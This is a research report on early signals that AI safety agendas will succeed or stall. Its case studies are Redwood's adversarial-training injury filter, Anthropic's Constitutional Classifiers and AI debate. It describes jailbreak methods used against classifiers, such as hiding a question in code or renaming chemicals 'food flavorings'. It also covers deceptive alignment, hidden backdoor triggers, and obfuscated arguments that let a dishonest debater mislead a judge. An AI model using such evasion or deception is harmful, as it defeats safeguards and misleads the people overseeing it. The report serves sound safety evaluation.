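# Early signals that an AI safety research agenda will pay off or stall

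## What counts as pilot evidence, and what counts as paying off

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including future systems whose work people may be unable to check. Much of it is organized into research agendas. A research agenda is a line of work, by several people or across several papers, that shares a method and an argument for how the method would reduce risk from AI. Researchers and funders have to choose between agendas long before anyone can test those arguments on the systems they concern. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) counts this choice among the hard-to-supervise tasks of alignment research, the part of the field that tries to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. Researchers and funders do have a proposal and a few early results to go on, and the question is how well these predict later results.

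People often use the word "agenda" more loosely than this report does. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey that sorts the field into about 70 agendas, says that an agenda can be held together by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". That standard covers both the Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic, which the reviewers call very coherent, and "iterative alignment", their name for the leaderless effort at most labs to improve models by adjusting their outputs. An effort like iterative alignment is nearly impossible to grade because nobody stated a goal for it, so this report uses a narrower definition that requires a shared method and an argument.

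Five agendas fit it well and have a long enough record to look back on. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which a model fails, and the developers train the model on those failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, tried this in 2022, aiming at settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, the search for ways in which people or weaker models can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

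Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem the Alignment Research Center posed in 2021, is the problem of finding out what a model knows even when its output is false. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each unit has a readable meaning, which would let them detect deception from the activations. In the fifth agenda, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can study the flaw and try out remedies. The term comes from biology, where geneticists breed flies with a known mutation to study it.

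The pilot stage of an agenda runs from its first statement to its first few experiments or results, before anyone invests heavily in it. Where it ends is a judgement call, which affects which objections count as early. For example, the 2018 debate proposal already included small experiments, so its pilot stage could end on the day of publication, or a year or two later, after others had had time to respond.

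### Four outcomes that people confuse

People who say that an agenda "worked" may mean that its founders reached their stated goal, that other people adopted the method, that the work changed somebody's decision, or merely that the number of papers and staff kept growing. An agenda can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The most demanding standard for paying off is that the agenda reaches its stated goal. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the original debate proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems. A debate experiment with encouraging numbers falls some way short of that goal.

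A follow-up paper is a weak form of adoption. Adoption is strong when a company or government body that had no part in founding the agenda uses the method to make decisions, such as whether a model is safe to release. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) falls between the two. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe. The paper only sketches how debate might support one, and one of its four authors, Irving, co-founded the agenda. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, with money from an Australian government department. This shows outside interest in debate as a research topic, but not reliance on it for a safety decision.

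An agenda pays off if it reaches its stated goal or produces a method that people outside the founding group use for safety decisions. Anyone who claims a payoff should say which they mean. An agenda stalls when progress towards its stated goal stops, even if it keeps publishing papers and adding staff. Growth in papers and staff doesn't count as a payoff either. Nor is a changed decision enough, because a failure can also change a decision.

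Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) grew even as one of its leading teams judged it far from its most ambitious goal, a true inventory of the concepts inside a model. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that 10 to 50 people worked on SAEs full-time. The 2025 edition put the number at 50 to 100 and listed 44 outputs. Between the two reviews, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, found that SAEs did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. These disappointing results did change a decision, as the team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

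The 2024 edition warns that "activity is not the same as progress", and even the growth in activity is less certain than it looks. The two staff ranges touch at 50, so strictly they are compatible with no growth. The reviewers also searched harder the second time. Their list went from about 300 links to about 800, but they estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, so most of the increase must come from better searching.

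Some of the DeepMind team's effort went into what the 2025 review calls pragmatic interpretability. The review lists three outputs for it, so a funder who ranked directions by paper count would have put it far behind the one the team was leaving. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the change as a pivot, which is a move by the same people to a different method or goal. Here the team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it instead took up safety problems on which it could test its progress with today's models. One team's pivot does not settle the fate of an agenda, since other teams may continue the work. Success at the new goal also should not count as evidence for the old one, though the two are easy to confuse when the same names appear on the papers.

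### Baselines, proxy tasks and two kinds of failure

A baseline is the simplest existing method for a task, which researchers compare a new method against. For SAEs it is usually a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect one property. For debate it is usually consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge decides without hearing an opponent. The comparison depends heavily on how much effort goes into making the baseline good. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels report that one kind of SAE probe, which used the whole text, had a win rate of 19.6% against baselines that used only the last token, or word fragment. When they let a baseline use the whole text too, the win rate fell to 8.7%.

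A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models, chosen because success on it should indicate progress towards the real goal. Agendas need proxies because the real goal usually concerns systems that don't exist yet. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious problems such as catching a deceptive model, they ought to make something possible now that was not possible before. So the team looked for an objectively measurable task that people outside interpretability cared about and on which SAEs could plausibly have an advantage.

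Progress on a proxy does not always mean progress on the goal. For some time SAE researchers tracked reconstruction error, which measures how closely the rewritten activations match the originals. Newer designs reduced this error, but Kantamneni and Engels found that the improvement did not carry over to their detection tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on the DeepMind pivot, also warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal. This favours pilot evidence, because a proxy is most trustworthy early on, before anyone has had much reason to tune a method to it.

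When a pilot goes badly, people disagree about what kind of failure it was. A structural objection identifies a flaw in a method's design that better execution would not fix. For example, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, observe that the original debate framework assumed an honest debater able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. For a problem of size 100, a polynomial budget might be 100 squared, or ten thousand steps, while an exponential one might be 2 to the power of 100, or about 10 to the power of 30. More training data would not remove that difference. The same paper gives new debate protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, so a structural objection can rule out a particular design without ruling out the agenda.

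An execution failure is a poor result that fixable choices, such as data, model size or training schedule, could explain. A defender can name one more thing to fix after nearly every bad result, so this diagnosis is credible only when someone changes the suspect choice and the result improves. The DeepMind team suspected that their SAEs had seen too little conversational data, so they trained them further on chats and closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. The other half is still unexplained. The team found it "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues" even with access to the models, code and data, so someone judging from a published paper should expect to do worse.

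### Dating the evidence

Asking whether early signals predicted an outcome only makes sense if the list of early signals was drawn up without help from the outcome. A simple procedure gets most of the way there:

1. Fix a cut-off date.
2. Write down the agenda's goal as its founders stated it by that date.
3. List only the results that were public by then.
4. Record the objections that people had already made.
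5. Only now look at the outcome, and put a date on that too.

Debate is one example, with a cut-off at the end of 2019. The goal is safe advice from highly capable AI, though a reader who knows the later experiments will be tempted to write down a high score for judges in one of them instead. The results are limited. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* mentions the 2018 experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and an analogy between debate and PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It also cites a 2019 demonstration that debate can train an image classifier. The doubt in the paper's title, about whether truth-telling is the winning strategy at all, belongs under objections.

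The cut-off excludes the best-known objection to debate, which is that a dishonest debater can bury a flaw in an argument so large that the honest debater cannot find it. The reference list of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* dates the post that set out this problem to December 2020. If the cut-off were one year later, the pilot evidence on debate would include a serious early warning. With the current cut-off, it consists of a promising analogy and some toy experiments. Neither date is wrong, but choosing one after seeing which makes the better story defeats the purpose of having a cut-off.

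The exponential-steps assumption is harder to classify. It was part of the 2018 framework, so in principle anyone could have noticed it, but the paper that removed it didn't appear until November 2023. Unless we find a written objection from before the cut-off, it should go in a separate column for flaws that were present but that nobody is on record as raising. Everything in that column deserves suspicion, because those are the entries hindsight is most likely to bias.

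### Where retrospectives go wrong

Psychologists call the underlying problem hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out give higher estimates of how likely that outcome was than people who don't know. It is one of the better-documented biases. *Complexity in simulation-based education* (2016) cites a review that found over 800 published articles on it, and notes that safety experts blame it for accident reports from which people learn less than they could.

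Findings on hindsight bias support working from documents rather than memory. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), people's memory of what they had expected shifted towards the actual outcome by about 7 points. Their ratings of how foreseeable and how inevitable the outcome had been moved the other way, by roughly 13 and 9 points. So hindsight does not always make the past look obvious, but it did distort recollection, and a retrospective that asked researchers what they thought in 2018 would be distorted too. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022), participants judged first with knowledge of the outcome and then were told to judge as if they didn't have it, and their probability estimates fell. Deliberately taking the earlier standpoint seems to help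 somewhat. None of these studies involved people assessing research programmes, so the size of the effect there is a guess.

Selection bias is harder to correct, because no analysis of five famous agendas can recover the forgotten ones. The 2024 review acknowledges that its unit of analysis leaves out "anything which doesn't have a manifesto", and the 2025 edition says that it mostly captures work one can already write a paper about. Both have a "Graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive. In 2025 it held only a few entries, compared with about 70 active agendas. These counts don't show how often agendas fail, because an idea that two people tried for four months and dropped was never listed, and a stalled agenda can still be listed as active as long as it produces papers.

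If a striking first demonstration is what makes an agenda famous, then every famous agenda will have had one, whether it succeeded or failed. Comparing only famous agendas would then show no link between striking demonstrations and success, even if there is a strong link across all the agendas anyone has tried.

First write-ups also tend to be too optimistic, even when the researchers are honest. Kantamneni and Engels describe being repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results" until they looked for a stronger baseline and the advantage disappeared. One apparent win on noisy data came from picking the best method by its test score. When they picked it on separate data, as a practitioner would have to, they could no longer tell reliably which method was better. They add that they had wanted SAEs to win. The paper that followed their first post some months later, Kantamneni, Engels and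 colleagues (2025), *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, was substantially more negative. In a dated retrospective, the post belongs with the pilot evidence, as it read at the time, and the paper belongs with the outcome if it falls after the cut-off. It is then useful to ask whether a careful reader of the post could have noticed that a strong baseline was missing.

Finally, some outcomes are still changing. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) added to the theory of debate in February, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raised a new objection in October. Any verdict on debate therefore needs a date, just as the pilot evidence does. A retrospective written in the summer of 2023 would have listed the exponential-steps assumption as an unrepaired flaw, and would have been out of date within months.

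## Adversarial training: a pilot that missed its own target

In adversarial training, an adversary searches for a model's failures. The adversary can be a person, a program, or a person using a program. The developers add the failures to the training data with the right answers, retrain the model, and let the adversary attack the new version. Ideally, they repeat this until the adversary can't find any more failures. Most academic work on the method concerns image classifiers and image changes too small for a person to notice.

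Redwood Research wanted to use adversarial training to prevent failures that must never happen. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, explained why in an August 2022 podcast episode, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Following Paul Christiano, he splits the problem of aligning advanced AI into two parts. One is oversight, or telling good outputs from bad ones. The other would remain even if people could judge any output perfectly, because careful judgement is too slow and expensive to apply to everything a system does in use, and a very capable system might need only a few actions to cause an irreversible catastrophe. A good average score therefore provides little reassurance. Adversarial training looks like a natural answer because it seeks out rare bad cases in simulation, where a failure leads only to another training update.

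### A filter for fan fiction

Redwood began in August 2021. A month later its chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, wrote in *Redwood Research's current project* (2021) that the team would modify a story-completing language model so that it never describes someone getting injured, without making the writing much worse. Injury stood in for catastrophe. He admitted that "never" was vague. Engineers count reliability in nines (99.9% is three nines), and he suggested aiming for "enough nines that we had to do something novel and interesting to get there". He also gave a more usable milestone, which was for the team to reach the point where it knew of no remaining unsafe outputs and then offer a bounty to anyone who could produce one.

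A generator read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and if the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. The team set the threshold at about 0.2%, low enough to reject roughly a quarter of harmless sentences. This did little damage because the generator could try again. Raters preferred unfiltered completions to filtered ones about 51% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

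Contractors played the adversary. At first they wrote snippets from scratch, watching the classifier's score change as they typed. The team then had GPT-3 paraphrase snippets to produce more candidates, and people checked whether each paraphrase still contained an injury. The most powerful attack used a rewriting tool that gave the contractor a violent snippet, highlighted the words that most affected the score, and offered replacements for any word, sorted by the score each would produce. The contractor had to find substitutions that got the snippet past the classifier but kept an injury in it.

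The team used people, despite the expense, because of what Shlegeris describes as a "no free lunch" problem: any automatic method that can spot the classifier's mistakes could run alongside the classifier and correct them. A useful adversary therefore needs information that the classifier lacks, which here was human judgement about what counts as an injury.

Ziegler and colleagues measured success in two ways. The first was the time a contractor needed to find a failure. In the final version of their paper, adversarial training raised this from 13 to 26 minutes with the rewriting tool, and from 20 minutes (95% confidence interval 16 to 24) to 44 (31 to 67) without it. The second was the failure rate on ordinary stories, which they estimated from about 100,000 fresh snippets. Of the 2,447 that contained an injury, the classifier let through 2 before adversarial training and 2 after. The estimated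 failure rate of the whole system went from 3.0 in 100,000 (interval 0 to 7.0) to 2.2 (0 to 5.6).

Ziegler relates the two measures to two ways a deceptive AI system might get past its developers. It could behave well until a striking change in its inputs showed that training was over, which is the danger that deliberate attacks are meant to capture. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that nobody would see it during training.

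The second measure had very little chance of showing an improvement, because the low threshold had already brought failures down to about 3 in 100,000 before adversarial training. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting a halving of that rate would take around 1.5 million labelled snippets, or about half a million dollars at the team's labelling costs. The test set was also narrower than it looked. The team had trained the generator on the alphabetically first part of a fan fiction archive, which turned out to be mostly stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. Ziegler conceded to AXRP that the test might therefore cover only a particular kind of injury.

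### From the first write-up to the retrospective

In its first write-up, earlier in 2022, the team presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. The team also claimed that finding one failure by random sampling would cost about $10,000 in labelling, while a contractor with the rewriting tool could find one for about $8.

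A reader objected that this comparison was unfair because a person deliberately looking for failures without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. When the team ran the missing comparison, the tool's advantage fell from about a thousand times to about one and a half times (13 minutes with the tool, 20 without). Redwood's researchers still believed that the tool helped much more with flagrant failures, but they hadn't measured that. Another reader pointed out that search time had only doubled, when he had hoped for an increase of many orders of magnitude. Both objections relied only on numbers in the write-up.

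By August, Ziegler was calling the results "a little bit disappointing". On 17 September he posted a retrospective under the username dmz, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), in which the team said it had fallen well short of its target. Adversarial training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor removed flagrant failures. Using the rewriting tools, one researcher took about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to get through.

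Another check, perhaps more telling, showed that the classifier had learned little from the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples the team had collected. At an ordinary 50% cut-off, it marked more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although people had labelled 79% of the corresponding training examples as injurious. The working system used a much lower cut-off, so training could still have shifted scores in a useful direction. But a model that fails to fit its adversarial examples is a poor test of whether adversarial training works.

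"We regret giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished", the team wrote, and it added a note to the original post. This is unusually candid for any field. The effort the corrections took also matters to someone judging a pilot, and the team described its follow-up as a quick analysis. A funder could have asked for the same things before the first write-up appeared: the fit to the training examples, one determined attack by a staff member, and the time people needed without the tool.

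### Bad execution or a flawed method?

The retrospective attributes much of the shortfall to fixable choices. The team had told contractors to drive the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the injury, so they drifted towards borderline cases, such as one in which a character only hints that somebody slit a throat the day before. The classifier saw few flagrant failures in training, so it is unsurprising that it still missed some. Paying contractors for the most blatant injury they could get past the classifier would have produced different data. The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and the team guessed that larger models would do substantially better.

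The team also updated the model only once while it was collecting examples with its best tools, so contractors could keep reusing a few simple tricks. More frequent updates would have forced them to find new ones. The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these attacks, in which case the doubling overstates how robust it had become. The update schedule is also fixable, but the team expected the underlying difficulty to persist all the way to very advanced AI. If an attack is too weak to fool a model, training on it may teach the model to resist only that attack.

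The choice of task is a more serious problem, because better execution would not have fixed it. The classifier usually failed because it misread the text. A larger model would misread less often and score higher, but researchers would learn little about the failure Redwood cared about, in which a model understands what it is doing and does harm anyway. So even an excellent result on the proxy task might have been little evidence of progress toward the goal. The team concluded that it should study "competent catastrophes", failures that only a capable model can produce. It suggested counting only vividly described injuries, which a weak generator would almost never produce by accident, and training the generator itself instead of a separate filter.

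Shlegeris raised the problem of defining failures in September 2021, in the first public description of the project. His post discusses a snippet in which priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the story continues, "A few did. And they were successful." Some classifiers judged it safe. He didn't count this as a serious failure, because smaller language models also continued the story as though Fil were fine, but he wrote that he wasn't sure how to define the failures a model should have been able to avoid. The project went ahead without a good answer, and the lack of one became one of the main explanations for its failure. A year later Ziegler told AXRP that the definition of injury had been too broad, and that he wished the team had tested against a narrow definition while training against a wider one for a safety margin.

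The method itself is also open to objection, because an adversary has to produce an actual input on which the model fails, and for some failures that may be impossible. Redwood's paper describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves whenever a standard scrambling function, applied to the input, produces a binary number starting with 80 zeros. Someone who inspected the model might discover this rule. But only about one input in 10^24 would trigger it, and there is no known shortcut for finding one, so the adversary could not supply any examples of the failure for training.

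The proposed answer was relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary may describe a situation without constructing it. Latent adversarial training puts this idea into practice by letting the adversary alter the model's internal activations directly, so that the model learns to behave well even in internal states that no known input produces. But some of these states may correspond to no possible input, and training against them could reduce performance without improving safety. The worry about hidden triggers is justified, since researchers later found that ordinary adversarial training can leave a deliberately planted backdoor in place.

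Redwood's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The team said it had not demonstrated a negative result, because suboptimal training choices could explain what it saw. That is fair, but it also means the experiment could not have counted against the method. The team planned to continue with simpler tasks where a program could check for failures, which would let the team try many more ideas. It worked on such tasks for several months, made less progress than it wanted, and later moved to other research. Nobody at Redwood returned to the injury task and showed that changing the suspect choices improved the result, so an execution failure remains plausible but unconfirmed.

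Earlier research might have been the best predictor available in 2021. Ziegler cites 50% as typical adversarial robustness on a standard image benchmark, against changes too small to see. Redwood let its adversaries write anything and wanted close to 100%. Critics later called the failure unsurprising for this reason. Defenders replied that almost any ambitious project looks obviously doomed after it fails, and that the real mistake was taking so long to notice that these techniques weren't working. Both points seem right. The earlier results were public before the project began, so using them isn't hindsight. They were good evidence that the project wouldn't reach "never", but much weaker evidence that it wouldn't produce a useful filter.

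### Filters with a narrower job

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) describes filters for Claude models that look much like Redwood's. The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules about what is allowed, generates synthetic examples from it, and trains classifiers on those examples to check what users ask and what the model answers. The classifiers should let ordinary chemistry homework through, for instance.

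The first prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version did about as well on synthetic tests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In a public bounty programme, participants found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many dangerous questions.

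Further attacks exploited the fact that the safeguards checked questions and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful question through a piece of computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the answer. Anthropic then replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This added about 50% to the cost of the safeguards.

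To reduce compute, the team put a classifier that needs little of it in front of one that needs more. The first classifier can flag conversations liberally, because a flag only sends the conversation to the second stage and doesn't trigger a refusal. In an intermediate version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reuses activations that the model computes anyway, and the second combines a probe with a separate classifier. The whole system uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone and adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

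Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each design to try to get answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions and they scored each of those answers as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The figures for the first three designs come from their paper, and those for the last come from Anthropic's summary of it.

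| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage system with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old pair, testers would find about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The three newer designs together had eight in nearly a million queries, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement than any single row. Anthropic also changed the questions and bounty payments between some rounds, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

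The results also depend on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that drew near-complete answers from the two-stage system without the probe. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. As of January 2026, more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version had produced no universal jailbreak. Given that experts broke its predecessor, this shows only that the attackers so far have not found one.

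Anthropic tested the final version in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the conversations. They flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Redwood's filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That was tolerable for a story generator that could retry without the user seeing, but a company could not turn away a quarter of its customers' harmless questions. The classifiers had a narrower job than Redwood's filter but a much stricter limit on false alarms, so they could not use the easiest way to lower the failure rate, which was to reject more harmless text.

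In other ways Anthropic's problem was easier. Redwood counted a single bad sentence as a failure. Anthropic's filter can miss some harmful answers and still be useful, because an attacker who wants help with a weapon needs detailed answers to a series of questions. The harmful subject matter is also much narrower than the range of ways a person can get hurt in a story. And only a capable model can give dangerous answers, which fits Redwood's recommendation that failures should require competence.

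Anthropic's filters defend against people who try to misuse a model, while Redwood's long-term concern was a model that has harmful aims of its own and waits for a rare opportunity. Success against jailbreaks is only weak evidence about defending against such a model. The filters are also not a pure case of adversarial training. The largest change between the two generations was a redesign that let the classifier see both sides of a conversation, and Cunningham and colleagues used no special training technique for it. They kept the original loop's practice of paying people to break the system and changing it in response.

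As of January 2026, adversarial training had not reached the goal Redwood set for it. Whether it paid off through adoption depends on how broadly one defines the agenda. If the agenda includes Anthropic's filters, a company outside the founding group has built a practical safeguard from the same basic parts. A funder who in 2022 judged the project only by whether Redwood's classifier ever failed would have been right about the project, but would have had little reason to expect a useful filter three or four years later.

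## Debate: an early objection, mixed experiments and a long repair

Redwood's adversaries were people looking for a model's mistakes, whereas in debate the adversary is another AI, which points out mistakes to a judge who might not have found them alone. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person picks as the winner the AI that gave the most true, useful information, and developers use the result to train both. After training, a user can take an answer without a debate, because the AI should already have learned that dishonest answers lose.

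Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle one narrow point about passports instead of comparing beaches, prices and weather. Debate works only if, in the proposal's words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors said that only experiments could show whether this is true in a given setting.

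### Why a weak judge might be enough

Their optimism came partly from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. A judge with limited time can check some answers that he could never have found, such as a completed sudoku. If he listens to two perfect debaters, he can settle any problem in PSPACE, even one that would take an astronomically long time to work through.

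One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. Bob objects, so Alice has to split her total, and she says 97 are below 512 and 76 are above it. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and Bob points to the second. They keep halving the disputed range in this way, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. About 330 rounds would be enough for all the primes of up to 100 digits, even though there are far too many to list.

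Bob can do this only if he knows the true count in every range, because otherwise he can't tell which half contains the lie. Irving and his co-authors offered the result as an analogy and didn't expect real AI systems to play perfectly.

Their one experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that could see only a few pixels, and two AIs competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time on its own and 88.9% of the time after a debate. With four, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

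These are large gains, but the experiment left out most of what makes debate hard. A debater could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't invent one, and Irving and his co-authors noted that debate only works if the evidence debaters reveal can't be a lie. Nobody had to follow a chain of reasoning, and the judge was a program, so it had no human biases to exploit. Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words. The pilot showed that competing AIs can select useful evidence for a judge that lacks it, but it left the central claim about lies and refutations almost untested.

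### The thousand-step argument

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win. Some gave evasive answers, and others used a word loosely and decided later what it had meant. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop each trick. To prevent ambiguity, for example, they let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that didn't know which part of the argument the debate had moved on to. An opponent who had kept two meanings open would risk contradicting himself.

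They had no answer to one trick, which they called an obfuscated argument. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 1,000-step calculation to show that a bridge will hold. The other debater, an experienced engineer, can tell that the conclusion is wrong because she knows many similar bridges. But the calculation doesn't follow the way she thinks about bridges, so she can't tell which step contains the error. The dishonest debater doesn't know either. The method that caught Alice's lie about the primes fails here because the engineer can't say which half of the calculation is bad. If the judge checks ten steps at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the error.

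Suppose instead that the calculation is right and the engineer is lying. She can make the same claim as before, that there is a mistake somewhere but she doesn't know where. Every step the judge checks turns out to be correct, as nearly every step did in the first case. To have a 95% chance of finding a single error among the 1,000 steps, he would have to check 950 of them, so the debate would save him little work.

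A debater can build such an argument without knowing where it goes wrong. He picks a plausible sub-claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He assumes it, builds on it and repeats. Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. It is easy to show that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 is not prime. A liar can still claim that it has no prime factor below some chosen size and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number, which is extremely hard. They didn't think this trick would fool anyone, because the honest proof looks so different. They worried more about the physics arguments, because they found no way to tell the dishonest ones from the honest ones.

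More practice or better debaters would not answer this objection, because the dishonest side would also get better at building arguments. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. They thought the same problem might limit iterated amplification, a related proposal for supervising AI by breaking questions into parts.

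Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the general problem several years earlier. So with a cut-off at the end of 2019, a general form of the exponential-steps objection had already been made. Barnes and Christiano added evidence that people could construct these arguments about ordinary physics questions, and that the arguments looked honest.

### Stories the judge could not read

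The next experiments used simpler disputes. QuALITY is a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions, and most of its texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question, with up to three quotations from the story. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Workers who also had the quotations did better than those with the story alone, but adding the arguments brought no further improvement.

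*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) was a follow-up that tested whether letting debaters reply to each other would help. Other writers added rebuttals, and 16 selected judges had five minutes per judgement. When judges had little reason to abstain, they were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% with only the story and quotations, a difference that was not statistically significant. A reader at the end of 2022 would have seen two null results and an unsolved theoretical problem.

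Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same questions but didn't let the judge see the story at all. Their 19 participants at New York University included 12 members of its debating team. Debaters could show short verified quotations, and the judge decided when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, where the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, accuracy did not differ between the two formats.

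The researchers expected better debaters to widen the gap between debate and consultancy. Mistakes by the honest debater caused 46% of the judges' errors in the human debates, and more skilled debaters should make fewer such mistakes. In the consultancies, 52% of the judges' errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, a problem that should get worse as consultants become more skilled. However, the two conditions were not perfectly matched, because the team developed the consultancy baseline only in June 2023, four months into collecting data.

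In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested AI debaters on the same kind of question. For each argument, their strongest system generated 16 versions and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. For AI judges the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This was the first good evidence from AI debaters that competition between persuaders can help judges reach the right answer.

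It came with the important condition that a tool marked each quotation as genuine or not, and the judges knew to trust only genuine ones. Khan and colleagues warned that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which their answer was correct. Debaters could choose which quotations to show but could not fake them, as with the pixels in 2018.

### Why the early gains looked large

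A judge who can't see the story is close to guessing, so almost any genuine quotation helps. Debate then gets credit for both finding evidence and exposing bad reasoning. Parrish and colleagues had already shown that quotations can help on their own. The original argument for debate is about reasoning, and a judge of an advanced AI may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

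Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separated the two effects better. They tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions each, including mathematics, coding, logic and image questions on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. All the judges were AI models. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with a weaker judge answering alone, debate had a clear advantage only on tasks where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and a small advantage or none on the others. Even on the hidden-text tasks, debate did no better than letting the judge read the text.

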